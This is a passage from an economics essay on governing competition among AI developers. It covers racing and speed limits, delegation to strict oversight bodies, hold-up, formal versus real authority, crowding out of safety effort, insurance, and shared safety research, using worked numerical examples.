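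Racing developers therefore put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule, which sets the share of computing power for capability research that is best for the three jointly, stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 6%. Gan then requires every developer to spend more of its computing power on safety:

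| Safety share at every developer | Risk when developers race | Risk under a common rule on research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Perfectly enforcing a promise by every developer to spend 25% on safety lowers the risk only from 75.0% to 53.6%, partly because developers respond by racing faster. Adding the common rule lowers it to 4.1%. With the common rule, the risk is only 5.8% even when developers spend just 5% on safety, so nearly all of the improvement comes from its limit on speed.

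These figures are illustrative calibrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce the assumed race. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller reduction in percentage points. If that risk is below about 12%, the model cannot explain, at any strength of contest, why developers would race as fast as assumed.

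The large advantage of speed limits also depends on the assumption that half of baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Under that assumption, multiplying the share by five makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast, while doubling the time available doubles what developers learn. A fivefold increase might speed up learning much more if safety research is short of computing power, as members of OpenAI's Superalignment team said theirs was. It might help less if the main shortage is of good ideas.

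The common rule is also extreme, leaving 0.06% of computing power for capability research for nearly six years, which is close to a halt. Gan calculates that the best rule delaying the finish by no more than 12 months carries a 47% risk, not far below the 53.6% under a 25% safety share with no limit on speed. The case for binding speed rather than safety spending is therefore much weaker than the table suggests for delays that governments might accept.

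### If the promise has to cover speed

Gan's model gives good reason to doubt that even a well-enforced promise about safety spending would be enough, because developers would still gain from getting ahead. The White House Accord that six American companies signed in September 2026, for instance, does not limit how fast they develop AI.

Speed seems easier to write into a contract than safety, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But limiting the share of computing power used for capability research again raises the problem of deciding what each chip-hour was for. Small evasions would also matter. Under a 0.06% limit, a developer with a million chips could use 600 of them for capability research. If it secretly moved another 5,000 from serving customers, only 0.5% of its chips, it would have more than nine times the permitted amount. Capping all training, whatever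 its purpose, would be easier to check but would also hold back safety research that involves training models.

Developers would still be strongly tempted to cheat, because a common rule keeps them level and a secret head start helps most in a close contest. In Gan's calibration, each of three level developers has a one-third chance of winning the prize, but a developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance.

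A speed limit also has to cover nearly everyone. When one developer in Gan's model slows to the common rule's pace, the other two, still free to choose, cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as when the rule binds all three. This is less encouraging than what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, which is that one company's commitment can slow the rest. The two results are compatible because rivals in Gan's model may respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down or speeding up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each company would have without it. One company's promise may help, but it seems a poor substitute for a promise from all of them. A rule that bound only American companies would also leave out Chinese developers, which Gan's three-developer model doesn't include.

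The commitment would have drawbacks even if everybody complied. People would wait longer for any benefits of more capable systems. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products also raises questions under competition law, as Gan acknowledges. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead companies to release AI too early, but also that some may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. A limit on speed would not address the second problem.

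### Letting developers choose whether to commit

A rule for everyone may also be unnecessary where the risk is low. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race in which developers can either take precautions, which require money and time, or skip them and move faster. Skipping them risks a disaster that would destroy the developer's own gains. Less successful developers tend to copy more successful ones, so the model shows which behaviour spreads.

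If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. Below about 33%, developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Between about 33% and 78%, they would all be better off with precautions, but skipping them spreads anyway. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without outside pressure. Punishing every unsafe developer helps in the middle range but discourages worthwhile risks in the low one. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle range, but it would have to know the probability of disaster, and early on it probably wouldn't.

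Han and colleagues instead let developers decide whether to sign an agreement to act safely. Only those that sign and then break the agreement face a penalty, which slows their development. Either the other party or an outside institution can impose the penalty, and Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations for the outside role. In the simulations, developers mostly stay out of agreements when the risk is low. In much of the middle range of risk, they sign and comply. Refusing to sign brings little advantage there, because developers that are willing to sign also skip precautions when they meet one that isn't. If penalties are weak compared with what it takes to impose them, some developers sign and cheat.

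This is a useful argument for sanctions that apply only to developers that have made a promise, but it is weaker for catastrophic risks. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developers that took the risk, so what is best for the group does not account for harm to anyone else. If outsiders could be hurt, letting developers opt out may no longer be safe, even when disaster is unlikely. The argument also assumes that whoever imposes the penalty can tell when a developer has acted unsafely, but safety work is difficult to verify.

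### Binding too early

Developers and governments have to make a prior commitment before they know much about the systems it will govern. Han and colleagues connect this with the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, that people cannot predict a technology's effects until it is in use, and by then it is hard to control. An early commitment might require years of tests for a danger that turns out to be minor and leave out one that nobody had thought of. Such mistakes are harder to undo if the commitment is easy to enforce.

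Governments may make this worse by rushing to lock in rules that suit their own companies. *The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay about strategic agents in general, warns that parties who each want to commit as soon as possible can commit too early, sometimes with disastrous results.

Whether the parties should wait depends on how likely they are to agree later. Suppose a rule fixed today has a 60% chance of suiting the systems of two years from now, which would save $100 million, and a 40% chance of being wrong for them, which would waste $80 million. Its expected value is $60 million − $32 million = $28 million. If the parties wait until they know whether the rule suits, they can avoid adopting a bad one, and the expected value rises to $60 million if they can still agree. By then, however, one developer may have a lead that it doesn't want to give up. If the chance of a later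 agreement is below about 47%, they should bind themselves now, even though the rule may be a poor one.

The parties could limit the damage by committing for a short period, or by agreeing in advance that the rule changes if certain test results appear. But short commitments give a developer that has pulled ahead an early chance to leave, and automatic changes help only with developments that somebody foresaw. To handle unforeseen developments, the parties would have to let someone revise the rule after seeing the systems, and would then rely on that person's judgment as well as on the original promise.

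## Delegating decisions when promises cannot be enforced

Delegation means handing a decision to another party instead of promising to decide it a certain way. Nobody has to describe the right decision in advance, so delegation can work where a court could not verify whether someone had kept a promise. It requires finding a party who will decide better, when the time comes, than those who delegate the decision.

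### Appointing someone stricter

The best-known argument for delegation comes from monetary policy. A government wants people to expect low inflation, because they then settle for modest wage rises. Once they have signed their wage contracts, however, the government will want to create unexpected inflation, because it makes labour cheaper and raises employment. Workers and employers anticipate this and agree higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a decision-maker will later want to depart from the rule that is best to announce now.

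Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who puts more weight on stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does. Such a banker is less tempted to create surprise inflation, so people expect less inflation. But the banker also does too little to steady employment when a large shock hits the economy. Rogoff concluded that the ideal appointee puts a large but finite weight on stable inflation.

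A textbook example shows how much delegation can achieve. Suppose the government wants employment 2% above its sustainable level, each percentage point of surprise inflation raises employment by 1%, and random shocks to employment have a standard deviation of 2%. Society's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between actual and desired employment.

| Who or what sets inflation | Average inflation | Society's expected loss |
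|---|---|---|
| A banker with society's priorities | 2% | 10.0 |
| A banker who gives inflation three times the weight | 0.7% | 6.9 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0% | 8.0 |
| An enforceable promise that covers every shock | 0% | 6.0 |

The moderately strict banker achieves about three quarters of what the enforceable promise would.

A regulator who decides on releases can face the same temptation. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million during development to find and prevent a flaw that nobody can remove afterwards. The model is worth $400 million to its developer and users, but with the flaw it is also expected to do $300 million of harm to everyone else. A regulator who sees the finished model and weighs benefits and harms equally will release it even with the flaw, since society still gains $100 million. A developer that foresees this will skip the search. If the regulator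 instead counted harm at one and a half times its value, it would block the flawed model, so the developer would pay for the search to protect its revenue, and society would gain $350 million. But the same regulator would also block an equally flawed model whose flaw no search could have found, and society would lose the $100 million gain from releasing it.

Rogoff's central banker sets inflation directly, whereas a shared oversight body would decide on model releases and leave developers to search for flaws. The body would affect developers' investment in safety only through how they expected it to decide.

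Governments have other ways to control a central banker, such as setting an inflation target or a contract that penalises inflation. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, find that a strict appointee can still be worth having alongside these instruments, which rely on regularly published inflation figures that anyone can check. Catastrophic AI accidents are too rare to be used to measure a regulator's performance, so an oversight body would depend more heavily on the judgment of the people who run it.

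### Control rights and hold-up

The right to decide also affects what people invest beforehand. In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore identify a firm with the assets its owners control. Owning an asset matters because the owner decides how to use it when no contract covers that use. Moore describes that article and an earlier 1986 article by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart as together making up the property rights theory.

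Suppose a developer could spend $60 million adapting its safety tests to one data centre, and the adaptation would later save it $100 million. If another company owns the data centre, that company can threaten to end the arrangement once the developer has spent the money. If the two would then split the saving equally, the developer can expect only $50 million, less than it would spend, so it doesn't invest. Hold-up is this kind of underinvestment, which happens when a company expects others to take part of the return through bargaining. If the developer owned the data centre, it would keep the whole saving, so it would invest.

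The theory favours giving control to whoever has to invest, which for safety is mostly the developer, but this is a weaker argument against shared oversight than it seems. The developer in the example could keep the whole return once nobody could take it away, whereas most of the return on preventing a catastrophe goes to outsiders, so a developer with complete control would still invest too little. The theory's conclusion also depends on what happens after the investment. Schmitz adds a later stage at which the parties can shirk, and shows that control by the party that does not invest can sometimes give the investing party a stronger incentive to invest.

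### Agreements that cover emissions but not technology

Hold-up can also arise between governments. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 committed 37 countries to cut emissions by 5% on average, in five-year commitment periods. Harstad (2023) points out in *International Climate Action* that it let each country decide how much to invest in technology. He models investment under agreements like this, in which countries can contract on emissions but not on technology.

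While emissions limits are fixed, countries have good reason to invest in technology that makes the limits cheaper to meet, because they keep the full saving. The problem is that in the next negotiation, other countries ask a country that has invested to cut its emissions more, because it can do so cheaply.

Suppose two countries are negotiating an agreement, and one could invest $8 billion to save $5 billion in each of two periods. If the agreement fixes both countries' limits for both periods, the investing country saves $10 billion and the investment is worthwhile. If the agreement lasts only one period, the other country can demand tighter limits that take half of the second period's saving. The investing country would then keep only $7.5 billion, so it doesn't invest. If ten countries shared the second period's saving equally, it would keep only $5.5 billion.

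Harstad's *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* finds that short agreements can be worse than none. Countries without an agreement emit too much, but they don't have to worry that good technology will weaken their position in the next round of talks. If frequent talks discourage investment enough, the loss outweighs the benefit of the agreed limits. Harstad's *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (2010) shows that the disincentive to invest also grows as an agreement nears its end, because a country has less time left to keep the full saving from its investment.

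A longer agreement postpones the next negotiation. A stricter one makes clean technology more valuable while the agreement lasts, which can partly offset what a country expects to lose later. A short agreement should therefore be stricter than a long one. Agreements should be both longer and stricter if each country's technology helps the others, since countries then have less reason of their own to invest.

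Renegotiation can even solve the problem if countries first adopt very strict limits for a long period, expecting to relax them together before it ends. If the talks fail, the strict limits stay in force. A country with good technology can live with those limits more easily than a country without it, so investment improves a country's bargaining position. The country that has failed to invest has to make the concessions. In Harstad's models, an agreement of this kind achieves the best possible outcome, even though it does not mention technology.

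### Why countries might join

Economists often predict that few countries will join a climate agreement, because a country that stays out still benefits from the others' cuts. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) find that joining can become more attractive when countries cannot contract on technology. Only a large group of countries will commit to an agreement long enough to avoid hold-up. If one country leaves, the others may sign only a short agreement, and all of them will invest less.

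For example, a country would leave if doing so saved it $3 billion and cost it $1 billion because the remaining members cut slightly less. But if its departure also turned a long agreement into a short one, and the resulting fall in investment cost it another $4 billion, it would stay. This reason for staying would disappear if countries could contract on technology, because the remaining members could then protect investment without that country.

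The argument depends on how quickly and cheaply countries can build clean technology. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a clean technology that countries can build quickly, and find that countries underinvest only in the kind that takes a long time to build. If the quick kind is cheap enough, hold-up no longer matters, and the threat of a short agreement cannot keep a large group of countries together.

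All these models assume that limits on emissions can be enforced. Battaglini and Harstad (2016) observe in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* that democracies have signed hundreds of environmental agreements in recent decades, most without effective enforcement or monitoring. A strict limit helps in later talks only if governments believe it will apply when the talks fail.

### From clean technology to safety investment

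For AI, the closest counterpart to an emission limit is a standard that a system must meet before release. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, and better methods make the standard easier to meet. Hold-up could arise if the oversight body raises the standard for developers that meet it easily. Suppose a developer spends $40 million to shorten a set of tests from six months to two. If the body responds by requiring three times as many tests, the developer is back at six months. The public may be safer, but the developer has gained no time from its investment and may not invest again.

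The body could reduce this worry by fixing its standard for several years, or by starting with a strict standard and relaxing it where the evidence allows. Published safety methods also help rivals, and in Harstad's models shared technology of this kind is a reason for longer and stricter agreements. The distinction between slow and fast technologies also seems useful here. Hold-up would probably do more damage to basic research on controlling AI systems, which may take years, than to a filter for dangerous answers, which a developer can build fairly quickly.

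The biggest difference is in measurement. Emissions are what countries want to reduce, whereas a safety test score is only an indirect measure of danger. Even a developer that expects to keep every dollar it saves may therefore invest mainly in passing the test. A long agreement also brings back the risk of committing too early, since a five-year agreement signed in December 2021 would have fixed its terms before ChatGPT was released.

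Bargaining positions would differ too. If talks about relaxing a strict AI standard broke down, releases would stop. The company best able to tolerate that might be behind in the race and have no better safety methods than its rivals. Strict emissions limits reward investment in clean technology more reliably because that technology makes the limits easier to bear.

### Formal and real authority

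An oversight body with the legal right to stop a release may still have little control over what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior has the final say, but if she learns nothing and their aims don't differ too much, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate recommends, which gives the subordinate real authority. Their examples of such pairs include a company's board and its managers, and a supranational authority and a country.

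If a bad project could do serious damage, automatic approval is no longer the best response. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides checkable evidence that rules out the harmful project. A safety case, in which the developer has to argue that its system is safe, works much the same way. A veto can therefore be valuable even to a body that knows less than the developer, as long as someone can check the evidence.

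A superior who investigates more gains real authority but can discourage her subordinate. Suppose her best project is worth 100 to her, and his favourite is worth 90 to her on average because their aims are close. Suppose also that the harder she looks, the less effort he makes, so that his chance of finding a good project is 100% minus hers. If she never investigates, he always finds one and she gets 90. If each has a 50% chance, her expected return is only 72.5, before subtracting anything for her own effort. If their aims were further apart and his favourite were worth only 50 to her, investigating would be worthwhile, since it would raise her expected return from 50 to 62.5.

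A developer that expects an inspector to impose a different safety plan has less reason to work out a good one. But Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as tax evasion and embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. Hiding a known flaw resembles tax evasion, while inventing a better way to find flaws resembles the projects in their model.

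Subordinates may also withhold information. In the model, a subordinate who has a 60% chance of finding and getting his favourite project will not help his superior investigate if her choice would give him only 40% of that project's value on average, but he would help if it gave him 80%. When aims differ a lot, people share more with someone who cannot overrule them. Developers might therefore tell a purely advisory institute things that they would keep from a body able to block their releases. This is a reason to give a body with that ability the power to demand documents.

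Real authority shifts towards the subordinate when the superior has too many cases or too little time. In one version of the model, every month of investigation delays a product that will soon be obsolete, so the superior approves it after a brief look. AI companies often replace their models within months, so an inspector would face similar pressure.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate can act without permission, but the superior can stop the project later at some loss to herself, so she intervenes only if the project turns out badly enough. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market resembles this. The arrangement protects initiative but works poorly for systems whose release nobody can reverse. If a developer publishes a model's weights, for instance, no regulator can retrieve all the copies.

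### When the common authority cannot commit

An appointee who is supposed to be strict may still give way when a decision becomes difficult. *Time Inconsistency and Free-Riding in a Monetary Union* (Chari and Kehoe, 2008) studies how this affects the members of a shared institution. In its model, several countries share a central bank but set other policies themselves. In one application, each government chooses how much to reform its labour market, then people set wages, and finally the central bank chooses inflation for the whole union.

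If the central bank can't commit to low inflation, high unemployment in any country tempts it to raise inflation. A government that avoids unpopular reforms therefore causes higher inflation for everyone but considers only the cost to its own country. Suppose the model puts equal weight on unemployment, inflation and the cost of reform, and unemployment would be 6% without reform. Inflation is then 2% if governments choose their reforms jointly, 2.4% if two governments choose separately and about 2.9% if ten do. If the central bank could commit, inflation would be zero, however many members the union had.

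In this model, members free-ride only because people act on their expectations of inflation. A benevolent central bank already balances the costs and benefits of inflation for the whole union, so a slight increase would by itself do almost no net harm. The harm arises because people in every country expect the increase and change their wages accordingly.

Limits on members' policies can help. In the example with ten countries, a minimum level of reform would lower inflation from 2.9% to 2%, but not to zero, because the central bank still couldn't commit. If it could, the limits would be unnecessary and possibly harmful. Chari and Kehoe reach a similar result for national bank supervision, which becomes too lax when the common authority can't commit to refusing bailouts.

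A shared oversight body could face the same problem. If it tends to approve flawed systems once companies have built them, as the even-handed regulator did in the earlier example, each government can let its own developers cut corners and leave the body to decide whether to approve the results. Developers in every member state then come to expect leniency. Governments would still need to agree on minimum domestic safety rules, even with a common body making the final decision.

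Chari and Kehoe's claim that a body able to commit makes such rules unnecessary applies less well to AI. They deliberately leave out direct effects of one country's policies on another, and they acknowledge that when such effects exist, cooperation can have benefits even with commitment. An AI accident can harm people in other countries without any decision by a common authority, so there is a case for limits on members' conduct even if the body can fully commit.

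Chari and Kehoe's model also predicts that governments will want to break the limits after agreeing to them, so complaints don't prove that the limits are badly designed. They point to Argentina, where they say the central bank routinely rescued provincial governments that had no effective constraints, and to the United States, which has an independent central bank and lower inflation. These cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because the two countries differ in so many other ways.

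### What could bind the body

Delegation moves the commitment problem from developers to the oversight body and the governments behind it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top of an organisation. Governments that create a shared body could likewise overrule it, cut its budget or leave. Delegation can still help, because outsiders can usually see when a government does any of these things but cannot see how hard a developer searched for flaws.

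The body's mandate could limit its freedom to give way. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, ask how much freedom to leave a central bank with private information about the economy. A tight rule prevents the bank from yielding to temptation but also from using that information. An AI mandate might require the body to block any system that fails certain tests and leave it free to judge the rest. This would work best for dangers that people already know how to test for.

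Appointments matter most where the mandate leaves room for judgment. Following Rogoff, governments could choose officials who worry more about accidents than the governments do, and give them long, non-renewable terms so that leniency would not help them keep their jobs. It would be harder to predict how strict a candidate will be, especially if every government proposes people likely to favour its own companies.

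A voting rule's effect depends on how it resolves disagreement among members. Suppose five states vote independently, and each has an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous system and voting to block it. If blocking requires all five votes, they would stop the system only 33% of the time. A simple majority would stop it 94% of the time, and letting any one state veto it would stop it more than 99.9% of the time. But if each state also has a 10% chance of voting to block a harmless system, the single-state veto would block 41% of harmless systems, compared with about 1% under majority voting. Real votes would not be independent, since a state with a leading developer has an interest in the result. Aghion and Tirole also note that a subordinate may be able to play several superiors off against each other.

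Governments could also weaken the body without changing its legal powers. If they funded it through annual contributions, they could threaten to cut its budget after an unwelcome decision. With less money, its inspectors would have too many systems to examine and would have to rely on what developers told them. Governments could make this harder by paying several years in advance, or by funding the body through a compulsory levy on developers, at a rate that neither the developers nor any single government could change.

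None of these protections would stop a government from leaving. As with a fine for breaking a promise, the losses from leaving have to outweigh the gains, for example because the remaining members would close their markets to the departing state's AI systems or stop selling it chips. Battaglini and Harstad's work suggests another deterrent, making the agreement long-term only while all the important states belong to it. But the harder it is to leave, the more reason a government has to stay out, or to join only if the body has very little power.

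## When oversight lowers or raises developers' own effort

Developers will respond to a shared oversight body before it has inspected anything. Economists call it crowding out if developers invest less in safety because they rely on the body's inspectors, and crowding in if they invest more because a flaw could now block a release.

Oversight can make the public safer even when it crowds out some of a developer's own effort. Suppose a developer's systems start with 100 flaws and it normally removes 80, so 20 reach the public. Once an inspector arrives, the developer removes only 60. If the inspector catches 70% of the remaining 40, 12 flaws reach the public. If the inspector catches only 40% of them, 24 do. Fewer flaws reach the public only if the inspector catches more than the developer stops removing, so a fall in safety spending isn't enough to show that oversight has failed.

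### A model with two developers

A small model shows when to expect each outcome. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

Two identical developers each build one system. Each chooses its safety effort s, which is also the probability that its system has no dangerous flaw, and pays (c/2)s² for it. A higher c makes safety work more expensive, and the square makes each improvement cost more than the last. Releasing a system earns its developer V. A flaw that nobody detects before release costs each developer L, because an accident at one company also hurts its rival.

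The oversight body examines both systems. If a system has a flaw, the body finds it with probability q (the detection rate). A detected flaw does no harm, but the developer keeps only a fraction r (the retained share) of its revenue. For example, r is 0 if the body bans the system outright, and might be 0.9 if the body lets the developer fix the flaw and release the system a few weeks later.

More effort helps a developer in two ways. It avoids the loss L in cases where the body would have missed the flaw, and it avoids losing (1 − r)V in cases where the body would have caught it. The developer keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more, c × s, equals the expected gain:

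s = [(1 − q)L + q(1 − r)V] / c

Without an oversight body, q is 0 and effort is L/c. If the two developers could make a binding joint commitment, each would also count the loss to the other, and effort would be 2L/c. The risk that a system reaches the public with a flaw is (1 − q)(1 − s).

With c = 10, L = 2 and V = 5, the results are:

| Arrangement | Effort | Risk per system | Expected profit per developer |
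|---|---|---|---|
| No body, no commitment | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Binding joint commitment | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Body finds half of flaws, developer keeps nothing (r = 0) | 0.35 | 0.325 | 1.46 |
| Body finds half of flaws, developer keeps 90% (r = 0.9) | 0.125 | 0.4375 | 2.95 |

Both the strict and the lenient oversight body make the public much safer than no oversight. But developers' effort, which is 0.20 without oversight, rises to 0.35 under the strict body and falls to 0.125 under the lenient one.

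The body raises effort exactly when (1 − r)V is greater than L, that is, when the developer loses more if the body catches a flaw than if it misses it. With these numbers, that happens when the developer keeps less than 60% of its revenue after a flaw is caught. The detection rate does not affect the direction of the change, so a better inspector makes developers more careful if being caught is the worse outcome for them and less careful if it isn't. A body worried about crowding out developers' own effort should therefore look first at what happens to a developer after the body finds a flaw.

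Developers earn the most under the lenient body because it protects them from accidents, including those at the other company, and takes little from them in return. They would have good reason to welcome such a body and then to argue for easy terms whenever it found a problem.

### When a body makes things worse

Total risk can rise only if developers were already fairly careful. If c = 10, L = 6 and V = 8, effort without an oversight body is 0.60 and risk is 0.40. If a body lets developers keep all their revenue after it finds a flaw (r = 1), they lose nothing by being caught, and effort falls to 0.6(1 − q).

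| Detection rate | Effort | Risk per system |
|---|---|---|
| No body | 0.60 | 0.400 |
| One sixth | 0.50 | 0.417 |
| One third | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| One half | 0.30 | 0.350 |

A body that detects fewer than one third of flaws makes the risk higher than it would be with no body, but the increase is small and the risk never exceeds 0.417. When r = 1, risk rises only if q is below 2 − c/L, which is possible only if effort without a body was above one half. Even a weak inspector is therefore likely to help with dangers that developers mostly neglect because outsiders would bear the harm. The danger that oversight will raise risk is greater for flaws that developers already take seriously, if the body's checks are unreliable and its findings carry no consequences.

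However, developers respond to the detection rate they expect, which may be higher than the actual rate. If they believe that this lenient body finds 90% of flaws, they cut their effort to 0.06. If it actually finds 30%, the risk is about 0.66, far above the 0.40 without oversight. In the model, overestimating the inspectors is much more dangerous than weak inspection that everyone knows is weak. The body could make developers' estimates more accurate by planting known flaws in test systems and publishing how many its staff found.

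A laboratory study by Hall offers some evidence that a safety net discourages voluntary effort. Participants could contribute to a shared good that required a minimum total. In some sessions, if contributions fell short, participants got their money back and went without the good. In others, a government stepped in to provide it and taxed everyone to pay for it. The possibility of a government backup crowded out voluntary provision. The game omits liability, reputation and much else that matters to a company, so the result supports the direction of the effect in the model more than its size.

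### What the model leaves out

Developers do not count losses to the public, so even their joint commitment ignores them. Making developers pay for more of that harm would raise L and therefore their effort. It would also make crowding out more likely, because a company that fears a ruinous accident will treat a good inspector partly as protection. If L is 6 and V is 5, for example, a developer would rather lose the whole release than suffer an undetected flaw. A body that finds half of all flaws and bans every system in which it finds one then lowers effort slightly, from 0.60 to 0.55, but risk still falls from 0.40 to 0.225.

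The model also leaves out racing between developers. If safety work lets a rival get ahead, c should be higher. Doubling c halves effort in every row of the first table but does not change whether the body raises or lowers effort. Competition may also make a blocked release hurt the developer more, since customers can move to the rival while the developer fixes its system. That would strengthen crowding in. But racing developers can also respond to better safety by speeding up, which the model does not allow.

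Another assumption is that the body is equally likely to catch a flaw however hard the developer has searched. That is reasonable if the two search in different ways. If both run the same tests, the body will miss the same flaws the developer missed. A developer could then skip the tests, let the body run them and release an equally safe system. The body would have replaced the developer's work without adding to it, which is a good reason for inspectors to develop their own methods.

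### Hiding flaws and preparing for the inspection

A developer whose system has a flaw gets rV if the body finds it and V − L if the body doesn't. The developer prefers the flaw to stay hidden when (1 − r)V is greater than L, which is also the condition under which the body raises developers' effort. The penalties that make developers search harder for flaws therefore also give them a reason to conceal the ones they don't fix.

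Under a ban on flawed systems, concealment can undo much of the benefit of oversight. With the numbers from the first table, if developers could easily lower the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.2, their effort would fall from 0.35 to 0.26 and the risk would rise from 0.325 to 0.59. Under the lenient body, by contrast, a developer that suspected a flaw would have an incentive to help the inspectors find it.

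An oversight body that wants both effort and honesty could be fairly lenient with a developer that reports a flaw itself, and severe with one that hides test results or denies access. The body would need to prove concealment, but an altered log or a missing test result is easier to establish than a half-hearted search for flaws.

Developers can also lower the detection rate without hiding anything, by training their systems to do well on the body's tests. This is the multitask problem again, since their researchers could have spent that time looking for dangers the tests don't cover. If the body keeps its tests secret and changes them often, developers will have a harder time preparing for them, but they will also learn less about what the body considers dangerous.

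### How insurers keep customers careful

Insurance creates a similar problem, which economists call moral hazard, because a company that can pass its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says insurers still make their customers safer overall if their efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that their cover encourages. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the answer.

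Insurers use deductibles to make customers bear part of each loss. They also charge riskier customers more, monitor customers' behavior and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. An oversight body could copy some of these methods. A lower retained share works like a deductible because it makes the developer pay for part of the problem. The body could also charge an inspection fee that rises with the number of serious flaws it finds.

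Some insurers also fund safety research and spread better technology, which makes it cheaper to be careful and so lowers c in the model. Under the lenient body, c would have to fall from 10 to 6.25 to bring effort back up to 0.20. Shared testing tools could therefore prevent crowding out without any extra penalty, but only if they cut c by more than a third.

Insurers have a mixed record. Trout lists cases in which they audited their customers' risk management or lobbied for stricter regulation, and others in which they set prices too low to win business or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. He sees considerable potential for insurers in frontier AI, but thinks governments would have to require cover for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer or one that the developers own jointly. An insurer that overlooks a danger pays for the accident,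 whereas an oversight body normally does not, so insurers have a financial reason to be thorough that the staff of a public body may lack.

### Free-riding on shared research

Some safety investment produces knowledge that every developer can use, such as a published method for detecting deception in a model. Economists call such knowledge a public good, because one company's use of it leaves no less for the others and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. Each developer therefore has a reason to let its rivals pay for it. If the oversight body funded such research, developers might contribute even less.

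The standard analysis, *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), finds that a small redistribution of wealth among people who contribute to a public good does not change the total amount of the good. Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* explains that this line of theory implies that if a government taxes contributors a fixed amount and spends the money on the same good, it may not increase the total.

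For example, two developers each give $30 million to shared safety research. The oversight body then charges each of them $10 million and adds the $20 million to the same research. If each developer cuts its own contribution to $20 million, it still pays $30 million in total and the research still gets $60 million, so neither developer has a reason to contribute a different amount.

This result has limits. If the body charged each developer $40 million, their contributions would fall to zero but could go no lower, and research spending would rise to $80 million. Spending would also rise if part of the levy fell on a company that had contributed nothing. If the body paid for research that no developer was funding, there would be no contributions to crowd out. The size of the effect also depends on what contributors know about each other. Barbieri and Malueg show that when some of this information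 is private, voluntary contributions can fall by less than, as much as, or more than the government spends.

Andreoni tested the prediction of complete crowding out in an experiment and found that it was incomplete. Participants who paid the tax cooperated significantly more, although in theory the tax should have made no difference to the total. He concluded that people probably get some private benefit from contributing. Developers do too, since a company that does its own safety research learns about its models and can attract researchers who care about the subject. Developers therefore seem unlikely to cut their research by a full dollar for every dollar the body would spend.

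### Developing faster because it is safer

Developers can also give up part of a safety gain by moving faster, even if they don't cut their safety budgets. Gan models a race between three developers that each devote 5% of their computing power to safety research. He calculates the effect of making that research more productive, as outside auditors might do by helping to direct it.

| Improvement in safety research | Risk if developers keep the same pace | Risk after they speed up | Share of the gain they give back |
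|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | – |
| 25% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 100% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

In the 25% case, developers raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%. In the 100% case, they raise it to 95%, the most they can use without reducing the 5% for safety. Across the three cases, they offset between 26% and 34% of the gain.

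Developers speed up when safety research becomes more productive because delay, which gives them time to learn about safety, becomes less valuable to them. Each month of learning removes a larger share of the remaining danger, but there is also less danger left to remove. At the pace developers set when racing, the second effect is slightly larger, so a 10% improvement in safety research makes a month of delay about 2% less valuable.

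Even in this model, better safety does not always mean faster development. Developers also race at maximum speed if safety research becomes a quarter less productive, because a month of delay then teaches them too little to be worth the wait. The estimates also depend on the model's assumed 75% risk of catastrophe. And they concern better research, whereas an oversight body would mainly inspect finished or nearly finished systems. If inspection reduced the remaining danger in a similar way, developers would have a similar reason to speed up, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

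In all three cases developers offset only part of the gain, so better safety research still helps. However, Gan holds the safety share fixed, whereas a real developer could cut it, so any crowding out would add to this offset.

### Rules for one company and the effort of another

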